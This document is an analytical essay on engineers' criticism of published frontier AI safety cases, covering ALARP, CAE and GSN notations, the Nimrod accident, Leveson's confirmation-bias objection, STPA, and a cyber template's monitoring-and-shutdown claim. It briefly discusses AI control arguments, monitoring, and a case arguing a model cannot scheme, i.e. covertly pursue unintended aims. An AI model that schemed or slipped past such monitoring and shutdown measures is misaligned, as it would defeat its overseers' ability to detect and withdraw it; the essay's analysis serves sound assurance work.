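# Safety engineers' criticism of frontier AI safety cases as informal and untested

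## What a safety case is and what AI developers have published under that name

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways write them, usually because they must convince a regulator before operation begins. Since 2024, AI companies and research institutes have published what they also call safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Several engineers from the older industries have objected that these documents leave out much of the established practice.

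Tim Kelly of the University of York wrote one of the standard accounts of that practice, *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003). He says a safety case should give a clear, complete and defensible argument that the system is "acceptably safe to operate in a particular context". He writes "acceptably" because absolute safety is unattainable, and "context" because almost anything, even a house-brick, is dangerous if misused. Kelly focuses mostly on the argument. Engineers often submit hundreds of pages of fault trees and failure tables without explaining how they bear on safety. Kelly warns that a company can therefore have a document called the Safety Case without having made the argument that a safety case requires.

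Safety engineers give "hazard" and "risk" fixed meanings. *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) wrote for its staff, defines a hazard as something that can cause adverse effects, such as water on a staircase, and a risk as the likelihood that the hazard will cause them, together with a measure of the effect. Engineers first identify the hazards and record them in a hazard log, then argue that they have dealt with each one.

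British operators must reduce each risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which can still leave some chance of an accident. They have to adopt a further safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The Court of Appeal set that test in 1949, in *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. It is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis because an operator may have to pay for a measure that costs more than it saves. HSE gives two extreme examples: £1 million is plainly too much to spend on sparing five workers bruised knees, but it is a proportionate amount to spend on preventing an explosion that could kill 150 people.

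### A small safety case

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) works through the example of an insulin pump. The table below gives a simplified version with two of the three hazards. The test results and some of the doubts are invented for illustration. The last column gives one defeater for each part, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence.

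| Part | In the pump case | A defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The pump is adequately safe for routine use. | A hospital reports that the pump injured several patients in routine use. |
| First subclaim | The risk that the pump drives blood sugar too low is ALARP. | A cheap dose limiter would prevent most overdoses, and the pump lacks one. |
| Second subclaim | The risk that the pump lets blood sugar rise too high is ALARP. | Pumps in service have stopped delivering insulin without sounding the alarm. |
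| Argument | The hazard log lists these two hazards and no others, so a pump that controls both is adequately safe. | Some patients are allergic to the pump's materials, and the log omits this. |
| Evidence | In bench tests the pump kept to the set dose and sounded its alarm when the tube clogged. | The engineers tested a prototype, and the factory has since changed the motor. |

The allergy contradicts neither subclaim. The pump may control blood sugar perfectly, but the top claim still does not follow. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls this an undercutting defeater, one that attacks the step from support to conclusion. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, like the hospital's report, and an undermining defeater calls the evidence itself into question, like the switch of motor. But in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for a method by Robin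 Bloomfield and John Rushby, "undercutting" covers evidence too weak for the confidence that the claim requires. The manifesto also says that evaluators have to search for defeaters when they judge a case, just as engineers have to search for hazards when they build a critical system.

A safety case can still hold after engineers find a defeater. Hawkins takes the allergy from past experience with infusion pumps, and he addresses it by entering it in the hazard log and adding a claim about it, which then needs its own evidence. He treats several other doubts about the pump differently. To answer the worry that users might modify it, he supposes that the makers have tests showing the pump is tamper-proof, which would remove the doubt. Factory tests cannot show whether users will follow the manual, so the operator has to supply training records and audits once the pump is in use. If engineers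 cannot resolve a defeater, they may assess its risk and openly accept it as a residual doubt.

Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is a notation for laying out a safety case. Each claim needs an explicit argument for why the evidence, or a set of lower claims, supports it. The pump case needs two of the five kinds of argument step that CAE permits. Decomposition splits the top claim into parts, and evidence incorporation ties a claim directly to a test result.

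Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) serves a similar purpose using a diagram. The engineer writes the top claim as a goal, then uses a stated strategy to break it into subgoals until each can be supported by a piece of evidence, called a solution. Other symbols record context and assumptions. Kelly's example is the control system of an industrial press. The top goal is that the control logic is free of faults. He offers two strategies, which are to show that the logic meets every safety requirement and to show that it avoids every listed software hazard. One subgoal is that, past the point of no return, the press can close unintentionally only if a component fails. A fault-tree analysis and a set of hazard-directed tests support that subgoal.

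Both notations date from the 1990s. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) credits Kelly and John McDermid at York, and Peter Bishop and Bloomfield at the consultancy Adelard, with the groundwork.

### Where safety cases come from

The practice is older than its notations and began in the British nuclear industry. Habli and colleagues trace it to the 1950s, while Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date its formal introduction to 1965, when the Nuclear Installations Act required a licence to operate a nuclear plant. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, explains that one of the standard licence conditions obliges the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case. The duty is still in force. Guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) lists separate conditions for producing a case for any operation that may affect safety and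 for reviewing it periodically.

The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases late, after the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea caught fire on 6 July 1988 and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) quotes the first, that regulations should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. Parliamentary regulations followed in 1992. Wilkinson, an offshore safety official in Australia when he wrote, argues that operators gain most from preparing the case. He describes an operator that, while writing its case, found long stretches of pressure-relief pipe with no emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million fixing this. He also insists on a competent, independent regulator with the power to prohibit the activity if the case has serious shortcomings.

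Under other regimes, the regulator specifies a safe design or procedure and the company shows that it has complied. British regulations of 1965, for example, barred anyone from using a power press after its tools were set until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device. The United States has taken this prescriptive approach to offshore drilling, and Paterson's *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* records the calls after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 to replace it with something closer to the British regime. A safety case gives the operator more freedom in how to achieve safety, but the operator must explain why its methods are enough.

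### What exists for frontier AI

Researchers have mostly published sketches and templates of safety cases for frontier AI. These outline how a safety case might be argued, and were not written to decide whether to release a particular system.

The much-cited *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) was written to prepare companies and regulators to decide whether to train and deploy more advanced models. It defines a safety case more narrowly than Kelly does, as a rationale that the probability of an AI system, together with the software and people around it, causing a catastrophe during a set period is below some threshold, such as 0.1%.

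Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four categories. An inability argument is that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm in any realistic setting. A control argument is that the model might be able to cause the harm if left alone, but not under the monitoring and restrictions in place. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause the harm but gives reasons to think it will not. In a deference argument, the developer relies on AI advisers whose judgement about other AI systems is at least as credible as that of human experts. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the categories in this order as models grow more powerful. They graded sixteen example arguments for practicality, strength and scalability to very powerful systems, and gave none of them full marks on all three.

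The British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, announced a programme of safety case sketches on 23 August 2024 and adopted the Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case. AISI judged that the models of the time lacked the capabilities to pose risks such as irreversible loss of human control, so arguments based on capability tests would be enough for them. It thought full cases for much more advanced models were not yet possible because too many research questions were open. It intended the sketches to map those questions, and told readers not to expect high confidence from anything written in 2024.

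*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, October 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, explains why safety cases might be useful to companies and governments and what one would contain: objectives, arguments, evidence, and the scope within which the case holds. In its illustrative case, an imaginary developer counts a risk as unacceptable if the chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths reaches one in ten million per year. It then argues that its model lacks the capabilities to pose such a risk, citing expert-set capability limits, test results and outside attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour. The developer must write a new case once improvements to the model use up a safety margin. Buhl and colleagues explicitly do not claim that a case of this form would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems.

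The most detailed of the early templates concerns hacking. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, a joint work of the Centre and the institute, set out in CAE how a developer might argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The argument runs downward in three steps:

- The developer identifies risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one example the model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
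- Each risk model gives rise to proxy tasks, such as capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking puzzles with a checkable answer.
- Tests then measure how the model performs on those tasks, alone or with a human.

The second step relies on what CAE calls substitution. It replaces the claim that a model is bad at finding vulnerabilities with the claim that it fails a set of vulnerability puzzles, which is justified only if the puzzles represent the real work. Goemans and colleagues call the template a proof of concept and state that it does not guarantee safety. In its accompanying post of 14 November 2024, *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, AISI invited developers to try such templates on real systems. It added that a full case would also have to address matters like safety culture and staff training, and that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results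 approach the danger threshold.

In February 2025, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, proposed safety cases as a way to act on the plans in developers' safety frameworks. Companies had released more than eleven of these frameworks by then. A safety framework is a company-wide policy on which dangers to measure and what to do when a model crosses a threshold. A safety case concerns one system, and it has to justify the thresholds as well as report that the system stays below them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already included safety cases, or something close to them, in their plans for more capable models.

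Google DeepMind then published a safety case for a model that people were using. Its 2025 paper on Gemini 2.5 Pro argues that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Stephen Barrett, Bloomfield and others reviewed the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They found its reasoning more explicit than is usual in public justifications for frontier models. However, they could not tell whether the company had used it in deciding to deploy the model or had meant it only as exploratory research. Because a safety case exists to support a decision, that uncertainty affects how good an example the paper is.

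Developers also publish risk reports on specific models, and readers easily confuse these with safety cases. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind describes scenarios in which the model might help someone do severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The company calls its harm estimates "highly uncertain" and says they are meant to help prioritise scenarios and indicate how much additional harm might result. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed some of them. Such a report can contain much of the evidence a safety case needs, but it is a safety case only if it also includes a step-by-step argument that the evidence shows the system is safe enough for a stated use.

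*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robotics firm that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots working beside people. The firm would need a safety case for the model as a component to build its own case for the robots. In August 2026 Barrett and colleagues reported that frontier developers do not make component cases available to customers.

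### The critics

Some of the engineers who criticise these documents built the methods that the documents borrow. But Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who studies accidents in complex and software-driven systems, has argued against safety cases in general since well before anyone wrote one for a language model. She objects that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook other evidence.

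Ibrahim Habli's group at York belongs to the tradition that produced GSN, and it wants AI developers to write better safety cases. Habli and colleagues conceded in 2020 that the evidence for the value of safety cases was poor in any industry. Feakins and colleagues set out the group's complaint that AI developers and institutes justify a finished model at release and skip the hazard analysis and through-life work on which a safety case depends.

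Bloomfield, now at City St George's, University of London, helped lay the foundations of CAE. Rushby, a computer scientist at the California research institute SRI International, worked for many years on mathematical proofs that critical software behaves as specified. Under their Assurance 2.0 method, a case that lists defeaters without resolving them has not justified its conclusion.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, objects that pressure to move faster is reducing the scrutiny of safety-critical systems. Another objection, based on nuclear and aviation practice, is that the tests behind AI safety cases provide far too little evidence about harms on the scale in question. The last is that the developer both writes the case and makes the decision, and no regulator has the authority to refuse.

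## Leveson's objection that arguing for safety breeds confirmation bias

Leveson objects to safety cases in any industry, so her criticism would still apply if AI developers copied nuclear practice exactly. She set it out in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (November 2011), during the American debate that followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster. She noted that engineers used the term "safety case" in many ways, and she limited it to an argument for why a system is safe.

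### The argument

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out evidence for what one already believes or wants to show, and to discount the rest. The argument has four steps, and Leveson, in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, a set of slides from about the same time, puts them most plainly:

1. The authors of a safety case know their conclusion before they start, because their task is to argue that the system is safe.
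2. People concentrate on evidence that confirms the goal they have set themselves, and they interpret evidence to fit it.
3. There is always some way to argue that a system is safe, and some evidence to go with it, whether or not the system is safe.
4. A persuasive safety case therefore tells a regulator little, and regulators should not certify a system on the strength of one.

The second step can happen even when everyone is honest. Suppose the alarm on the insulin pump sounds late in one test out of fifty. An engineer trying to show that the pump is safe may sincerely conclude that the test rig was at fault, while one trying to show that it is dangerous will run the test again.

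The third step would hold even if people had no biases. For example, the pump that causes allergies passes the same bench tests as a harmless one.

The first step is easier to dispute, because it relies on Leveson's narrow definition. Kelly asks only for an argument that a system is acceptably safe, so the author can admit that some risks remain. In practice the difference may be small, because an author whose employer wants permission to operate still knows which answer the employer hopes for.

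Leveson later put more weight on timing. In *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, Leveson and Thomas (2023) point out that early design decisions affect safety the most and are the hardest to reverse. Engineers who first check safety after the design is finished have a strong incentive to find a minor patch that they can argue is "safe enough", because the best solution might mean redoing much of the work. This motive is financial, so training people to recognise their biases would not remove it. According to her summary in *Nancy's White Papers*, Leveson's 2020 white paper on GSN also criticises the effort put into assuring safety after the design is complete.

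### Setting out to show that the system is unsafe

Leveson's remedy is for safety specialists to try to show that a system is unsafe. The engineers who design it already try to make it safe and usually believe that they have succeeded, so another argument that it is safe adds little. In a July 2020 talk, which a software engineer reported in the blog post *All we can do is find problems* (2020), she said that hazard analysis can find problems but can never prove that none exist, and that the right psychological goal is exploration rather than "confirmation".

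Leveson's method of hazard analysis is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Engineers mostly use older methods, such as fault trees, to identify which parts could break. Leveson argues that many accidents, especially those involving software, happen when every part does what its designers specified but the specification is wrong. She therefore treats safety as a problem of control. On this view, the important fact about the space shuttle Challenger accident is that the O-ring seal did not control the release of hot gas.

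In a 2025 thesis listed by MIT, Wataru Suzuki applied STPA to the semi-automatic driving planned for the Tokaido Shinkansen, a high-speed railway in Japan. One danger he identified was that a train might leave while a passenger stood undetected between the train doors and the platform doors. The table shows that danger at each of the method's four stages, with some details invented for illustration.

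| Stage | What the analysts do | On the railway |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and hazards | Name the harms to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. | A passenger dies. The hazard is a train moving while someone stands between the two sets of doors. |
| Control structure | Draw who or what gives commands to whom, and what feedback comes back. | The driver commands the automatic controller, which drives the train. Door sensors and station staff report to the driver. |
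| Unsafe control actions | For each command, ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, to omit it, to mistime it, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. | The driver gives the command to depart while a passenger is in the gap. |
| Loss scenarios | Work out why a controller would behave that way. | Both sets of doors correctly report that they are closed. No sensor covers the gap, so the driver believes it is empty. |

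The last stage gives the designers something to fix, in this example a sensor for the gap. The accident could happen without anything breaking, so a search for broken parts could have missed it. The control structure can also extend up to managers and regulators, whose decisions the analysts examine in the same way.

The best-known use of the method was on the American missile defence system. Pereira, Lee and Howard (2006), in *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment*, describe how the Missile Defense Agency was combining weapons and sensors from separate programmes. The assessors looked for ways the system could launch an interceptor by accident, and were "non-advocate" in that they were not there to defend it. According to Leveson, they found so many that the agency delayed deployment and testing for six months. In many of the scenarios every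 component worked as intended, and the hazard came from a case the software did not cover or from an obscure timing problem.

In 2022, Faisal Jamal and colleagues ran a stronger test, comparing STPA with HAZOP, the standard hazard study in the chemical industry. They gave the same real system to two independent teams of qualified experts, one for each method. The system had flaws that had already led to a costly incident, but neither team knew about them. According to MIT's summary, the STPA team made recommendations that would have prevented the incident, and the HAZOP team missed them. The study covered only one system, and its co-author John Thomas wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, but the blinding still makes it better evidence than most in this field.

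Neither study compared STPA with a safety case, and the two can be used together. Engineers have included STPA results as evidence in GSN diagrams. In a project reported in 2021, staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried STPA and found real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had missed. They judged it a suitable complement to existing reviews.

If hazard analysis can never show that a system is free of problems, the remedy still requires somebody to decide when the analysts have looked hard enough and the system may operate. In her slides, Leveson points to the American military standard MIL-STD-882, under which the developer writes a safety plan for the customer to approve, then tracks every hazard through the life of the system until eliminating or controlling it. But the customer must still judge whether a hazard is under control and will want reasons, which look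 much like a safety case once written down.

### Nimrod XV230

The accident Leveson and other critics cite most often is the loss of Nimrod XV230, an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. Shortly after air-to-air refuelling, leaking fuel ignited on a hot pipe in the lower fuselage. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic system to put it out. All fourteen people on board died.

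The Nimrod had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, told nuclear engineers in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the whole job to the aircraft's manufacturer, by then part of BAE Systems, which took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrods at RAF Kinloss took part, and very few people there knew the document existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

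About 40% of the risks in the safety case, including the fatal one, were still open, meaning nobody had shown that they were adequately controlled. Haddon-Cave also reported in 2009 that about 30% of the hazards were unclassified, meaning nobody had rated their severity. The safety case also failed to address the missing fire suppression, although fuel ran close to pipes at 400 degrees. Haddon-Cave called the safety case the best opportunity to find the fatal risk. He found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for thirty years.

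He concluded that the military had developed a culture of "paper safety", in which people produced documents declaring equipment safe without making it safer. Safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security.

Leveson's slides overstate the inquiry's findings when they say it placed primary responsibility for the Nimrod accident on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave lists seven factors that combined over three decades, beginning with poor design in the 1960s and fuel leaks that raised no concern in the 1970s and 1980s. The list also includes heavier use, an ageing fleet and budget cuts, with the safety case sixth. MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* is closer to the findings when it calls the use of safety cases a major contributor. The Nimrods had been flying with the flaw for decades before anyone wrote the safety case,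 which then failed to identify it.

The problems extended beyond Nimrod. Haddon-Cave found a dozen faults in military safety cases generally, and Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints about railways in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash. An Assistant Chief Inspector of Railways told Cullen that having consultants write safety cases was "completely ineffective". An auditing expert said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

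Only some of these faults are closely related to confirmation bias. Haddon-Cave complained that people preparing safety cases argued that equipment was safe without asking how hazards might make it unsafe, and that they tended to give the answer the customer wanted. Both complaints match Leveson's objection. But Haddon-Cave also complained about length, cost, obscure language and authors who had never seen the aircraft, and a team trying to prove a system dangerous could have the same problems. Nimrod is therefore good evidence that organisations can produce a reassuring safety case for a dangerous system, but weaker evidence that the goal of arguing for safety makes them do it.

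Haddon-Cave shared part of Leveson's diagnosis. He recommended that the military rename safety cases "Risk Cases", so that people would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety, and give operators and maintainers a major role in writing them. He also agreed with Kelly and John McDermid that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and identify where more work was needed. But he recommended that the Ministry keep the concept, and he told the nuclear engineers that safety cases were "invaluable".

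### How good is the evidence for the bias?

Haddon-Cave also warned that the top goal in a GSN diagram states that the system is safe, so engineers must take care to derive that conclusion from the logic rather than fit the logic to it. He had seen diagrams several yards long and thought their complexity gave false comfort.

Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, used an experiment to study whether the notation engineers use for a safety argument affects the argument they produce. He starts from earlier research that, by his account, showed it is extremely difficult or even impossible to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. Such an experiment can help engineers choose a notation, but it cannot settle Leveson's larger claim, because engineers writing a safety case are arguing for safety whichever notation they use.

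Safety researchers have also studied accidents for signs of "probative blindness". A safety activity is probatively blind if it makes people more confident but cannot reveal a danger. For example, reviewers might check only that every section of a document is present, then report that the system has passed. One such exercise need not lead to disaster, because engineers usually have several chances to spot a hazard. But if an organisation makes a habit of it, its beliefs about safety can grow less accurate even while its staff work very hard. The researchers built the idea from past accidents, which are reasonable evidence for describing the phenomenon but cannot show how common it is in organisations that have had no accident. The idea also isn't specific to safety cases, since a checklist inspection can be just as probatively blind.

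Safety engineers argued about that last point on a mailing list in February 2014. In the thread *NYTimes*, Leveson (2014) wrote that a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because a company that follows it does not choose what to tell the regulator. Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld disagreed. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, Ladkin (2014) reported that one study had found the bias played no role in people's ability to detect logical fallacies. He also worked with people who assess critical systems for a living, and could see no psychological reason why safety cases should be worse than prescriptive rules.

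The study Ladkin cites does not answer Leveson's main worry, because someone can be excellent at spotting fallacies in a finished argument and still fail to run the test that would have undermined it. Leveson's own claim about processes is too strong, though, because a mandatory process limits people's choices without eliminating them. The tasks in MIL-STD-882 are "tailorable", meaning people choose which ones apply, and anyone using STPA has to decide which losses to include and which scenarios to pursue.

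In the same discussion, Tracy White (2014) described writing a safety case for an emergency door release on a passenger train, a device recommended by an official inquiry into a rail accident. White set out to show that it made the train safer, but the evidence showed that it increased the overall risk and that the operator would do better to disable or remove it. This is one author's recollection, but it is a counterexample to the idea that nobody can write a safety case honestly. White added that a dishonest engineer can hide a bad test result under prescriptive rules too.

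Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, think that some of Leveson's criticisms rest on false premises but find the risk of confirmation bias credible. Their view seems the fairest reading. To test for the bias directly, researchers could give two teams the same flawed system, ask one to argue that it is safe and the other to show that it is not, and count the flaws each team reports. The blind comparison of STPA with HAZOP came close to this design, but both teams were looking for hazards.

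### Two replies

Peter Wilkinson, who helped to develop Britain's offshore safety case regime, reviewed Leveson's paper in December 2011. In *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, he first objects to her statement that some industries with safety cases "have experienced much higher accident rates, such as offshore oil exploration and production". She gives no source for it, and he says that published North Sea data do not support it. His data begin only in the late 1990s, several years after the regime started, so they cannot show whether accidents fell when it began. He admits that major accidents are too rare, and have too many causes, for anyone to isolate the effect of safety cases easily.

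Wilkinson also questions Leveson's comparison with American nuclear submarines, which she offers as an example of safety achieved by other means. One organisation runs the submarines and has only a few classes of them, so it can write detailed rules that suit them all. Offshore, many companies operate drilling rigs, fixed platforms and floating production ships, and even platforms that look alike differ in design and equipment. He thinks rules alone could not have kept up with changes in the technology.

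He largely agrees with Leveson about confirmation bias, and his remedy is a strong regulator. He says that the British and Australian regimes insist that the regulator rigorously challenge safety cases because of this bias, and that Leveson gives this scrutiny too little attention. He adds that prescriptive rules have the same weakness as safety cases, since they amount to a promise that anyone who follows them will be safe.

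Wilkinson spent a decade regulating offshore safety and then became the principal architect of Australia's offshore regulator, so he is defending a system he helped to build. His remedy is also limited by what the regulator receives. It can challenge the reasoning in the file, but the file will not include tests that nobody ran or results that nobody reported. To find those gaps, its staff need the expertise to know what is missing and the power to demand it.

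In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby offer a different remedy, to be applied while the safety case is still being written. They accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern and consider outside reviewers a good defence, but say that reviewers usually arrive near the end and only occasionally. Their method therefore has the people writing the case search for defeaters at every step and consider whether each piece of evidence would look the same if the claim were false. If it would, it doesn't count as support. This addresses Leveson's point that there is always some evidence to cite for safety, because it rules out evidence that a dangerous system would produce just as readily. It is less of an answer to her point about motivation, because people searching for doubts about their own safety case may stop once they have found a few that they can easily answer.

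### AI developers writing about their own models

An AI company that has spent heavily on training a model usually wants to release it. If the company also writes the safety case, the people writing it know which conclusion the company wants, just as they do at an oil operator. Working on AI doesn't make people less prone to confirmation bias, so the first two steps of Leveson's argument apply equally to AI.

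Leveson's claim that there is always some evidence for safety may apply even more strongly to AI, at least for inability arguments. To support the claim that an insulin pump works, engineers have to show it delivering the right dose, which a bad pump is unlikely to do by luck. To support an inability argument, a developer has to show its model failing at dangerous tasks, but a model can also fail because the testers wrote poor instructions, gave it the wrong tools or stopped after too few attempts. Half-hearted testing therefore produces reassuring results, and the testers may not realise that it was half-hearted.

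Testers who try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model partly counter this bias, because they are trying to show that the model is unsafe, as Leveson recommends. The illustrative safety case by Buhl, Sett and colleagues cites such testing by outsiders. How much it reduces the bias depends on whether the testers can choose their own targets, how much time and access they have, and whether the developer must report what they find.

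Such testing is less useful against dangers that nobody thought to list. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), by two specialists in the assurance of critical systems, identifies three main ways AI assurance could fail, one of which is addressing the wrong risks. A developer that draws its list of dangers from its own safety framework can test each one thoroughly and still miss something as simple as the allergy in the pump example.

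The lessons of Nimrod apply only in part to frontier AI. Developers write about their own models, so they avoid the problem of outside consultants who had never seen the aircraft, but they also lose any independence an outsider might have had. The Nimrod was believed to be safe because it had flown for thirty years, and an AI developer might similarly take comfort from earlier models that caused no catastrophe, even though the new one can do things they could not. Wilkinson's remedy assumes a regulator with the power to refuse, which AI developers do not face when they publish a safety case.

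Simon Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, gave Leveson's own method, STPA, a first trial on frontier AI. He applied it to the scenario in a published sketch of a control safety case, which relies on monitoring and restrictions. He listed the unsafe control actions in that scenario and worked out how some of them might come about. He concluded that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss, and suggested using it alongside capability thresholds and model tests, partly to check their coverage. He also thought language models could do some of the work, reducing the burden on human experts.

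This was a worked example on a single hypothetical deployment, so it shows that analysts can apply STPA to frontier AI but not that they find more dangers with it than with other methods. STPA is also better suited to the people, software and procedures around a model than to the model itself. Analysts can specify what a monitor or a member of staff must do, and engineers can design for that. Developers train a model rather than write its behaviour line by line, so they cannot simply add a safety requirement and confirm that it holds. Leveson and Thomas leave how to assure that an AI component meets its safety requirements as a research question.

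## The objection that AI safety cases are informal

An engineer who calls an AI safety case informal may mean that it cites evidence for a claim without arguing that the evidence is enough. The engineer may also mean that nobody searched systematically for hazards before writing it, or that it covers only the decision to release the model and not how the developer built the model and will run it. A safety case can have any one of these faults without the others. None of them concerns "formal methods", the mathematical proofs that some engineers use to check software. The York critics expect formal methods to be hard to apply to large neural networks.

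Feakins and colleagues make all three complaints in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They released it in March 2026, and a shorter version appeared in conference proceedings in July. They list thirteen examples of the work they have in mind, including the papers by Clymer, Buhl, Goemans and their colleagues and the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Borrowing a track record

Their central argument starts from the reason AI researchers give for using safety cases at all. It has three steps and a condition:

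1. Engineers have used safety cases in safety-critical industries.
2. Those industries have useful techniques that people can carry over to frontier AI.
3. Developers should therefore use safety cases for frontier AI.

The second step supports the conclusion only if somebody actually carries the techniques over. A hospital that introduced pilots' checklists but let surgeons fill them in after the operation could not cite aviation's safety record as a reason to trust its checklists.

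On a strict reading, the condition fails only if AI researchers carried over nothing, and Feakins and colleagues report that every article they surveyed draws on safety-critical methods or literature in some form. The critics must therefore argue that researchers left out the techniques that made older safety cases work. That is harder to show, because nobody has good evidence about which techniques those were. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 figure that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN, but the Nimrod crashed despite having a safety case, and the figure shows only that the notation was common, not that it prevented accidents.

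AI researchers, too, justify safety cases by more than their track record in other industries. Clymer and colleagues introduce the safety case as a method from six British industries. But Buhl, Sett and colleagues also argue that writing out an explicit argument helps people find weaknesses in a risk assessment, and that the format lets developers choose methods to suit a new kind of system. They admit that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Their first reason would hold even if no other industry had written a safety case, as long as the argument is explicit.

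### A claim with no argument beneath it

The most specific charge concerns one claim in the cyber template. Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which a developer can list and test for, and novel ones, which nobody can list in advance. For the novel ones they propose to watch for attacks after release. Claim C2.2, as Feakins and colleagues quote it, reads "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". Three items of evidence sit directly beneath it:

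- E2.1 is evidence that the developer adequately monitors the system, its downstream use and the wider threat landscape.
- E2.2 is a protocol for revising the safety case if monitoring uncovers a new risk.
- E2.3 is an emergency protocol for taking the system offline.

Feakins and colleagues object that C2.2 has evidence where it should have an argument. They are right, because Goemans and colleagues' own rules for the template require authors to refine a claim until it is specific enough for evidence to substantiate. CAE lets an author tie evidence directly to a claim, but this suits a claim like "the model scored below the threshold on this test", not a claim about attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which no document can directly confirm.

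Hawkins explains what is missing using a model of argument that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin developed in the 1950s. Between the data and the claim there has to be a warrant, which is the reason the data support the claim, and the warrant may need backing of its own. The natural warrant for C2.2 is that the developer could notice a novel attack and stop it before it did unacceptable harm. That is a statement about time:

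time to detect + time to decide + time to withdraw < time to unacceptable harm

Hawkins recommends a method of Kelly's for building such a step. The engineer states the claim and its context, chooses a strategy and states its basis, then breaks the claim into subclaims until evidence can support each one. C2.2 might become "While the model runs only on the developer's servers, novel cyberattacks that use it pose no unacceptable risk." The strategy is to show that the inequality above holds. The table gives four subclaims, with wording and times invented for illustration.

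| Subclaim | Evidence that could support it | A defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The developer would detect a novel attack within three days. | Exercises in which testers stage attacks that the monitoring team has not seen before. | Attackers may use the model's output on machines that the developer cannot observe. |
| Managers would decide to withdraw the model within one day of an alert. | Records of rehearsals, and the name of someone with the authority to order a shutdown. | A shutdown would cost the company customers, so managers might delay. |
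| Engineers could take the model offline within two hours, which would stop the attack. | A timed shutdown test. | Malware that the model has already written would keep spreading. |
| No novel attack would do unacceptable harm in its first four days or so. | None in the template. | Harm could arrive within hours. |

The template includes evidence relevant to the first three subclaims but none for the last. A developer could therefore have excellent monitoring and well-written protocols even if C2.2 were false. The protocols are also weaker evidence than they look, because a document describing a shutdown procedure does not show that the procedure works.

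Goemans and colleagues recognized much of this. The defeaters they list include the possibility that harm could happen faster than monitoring can catch it, and developers' strong incentives not to shut a model down. They say that a comprehensive safety case should address both, but they leave both unanswered. Their template treats the speed of harm as a caveat, whereas an explicit argument step would have made it a claim that the developer had to support or give up.

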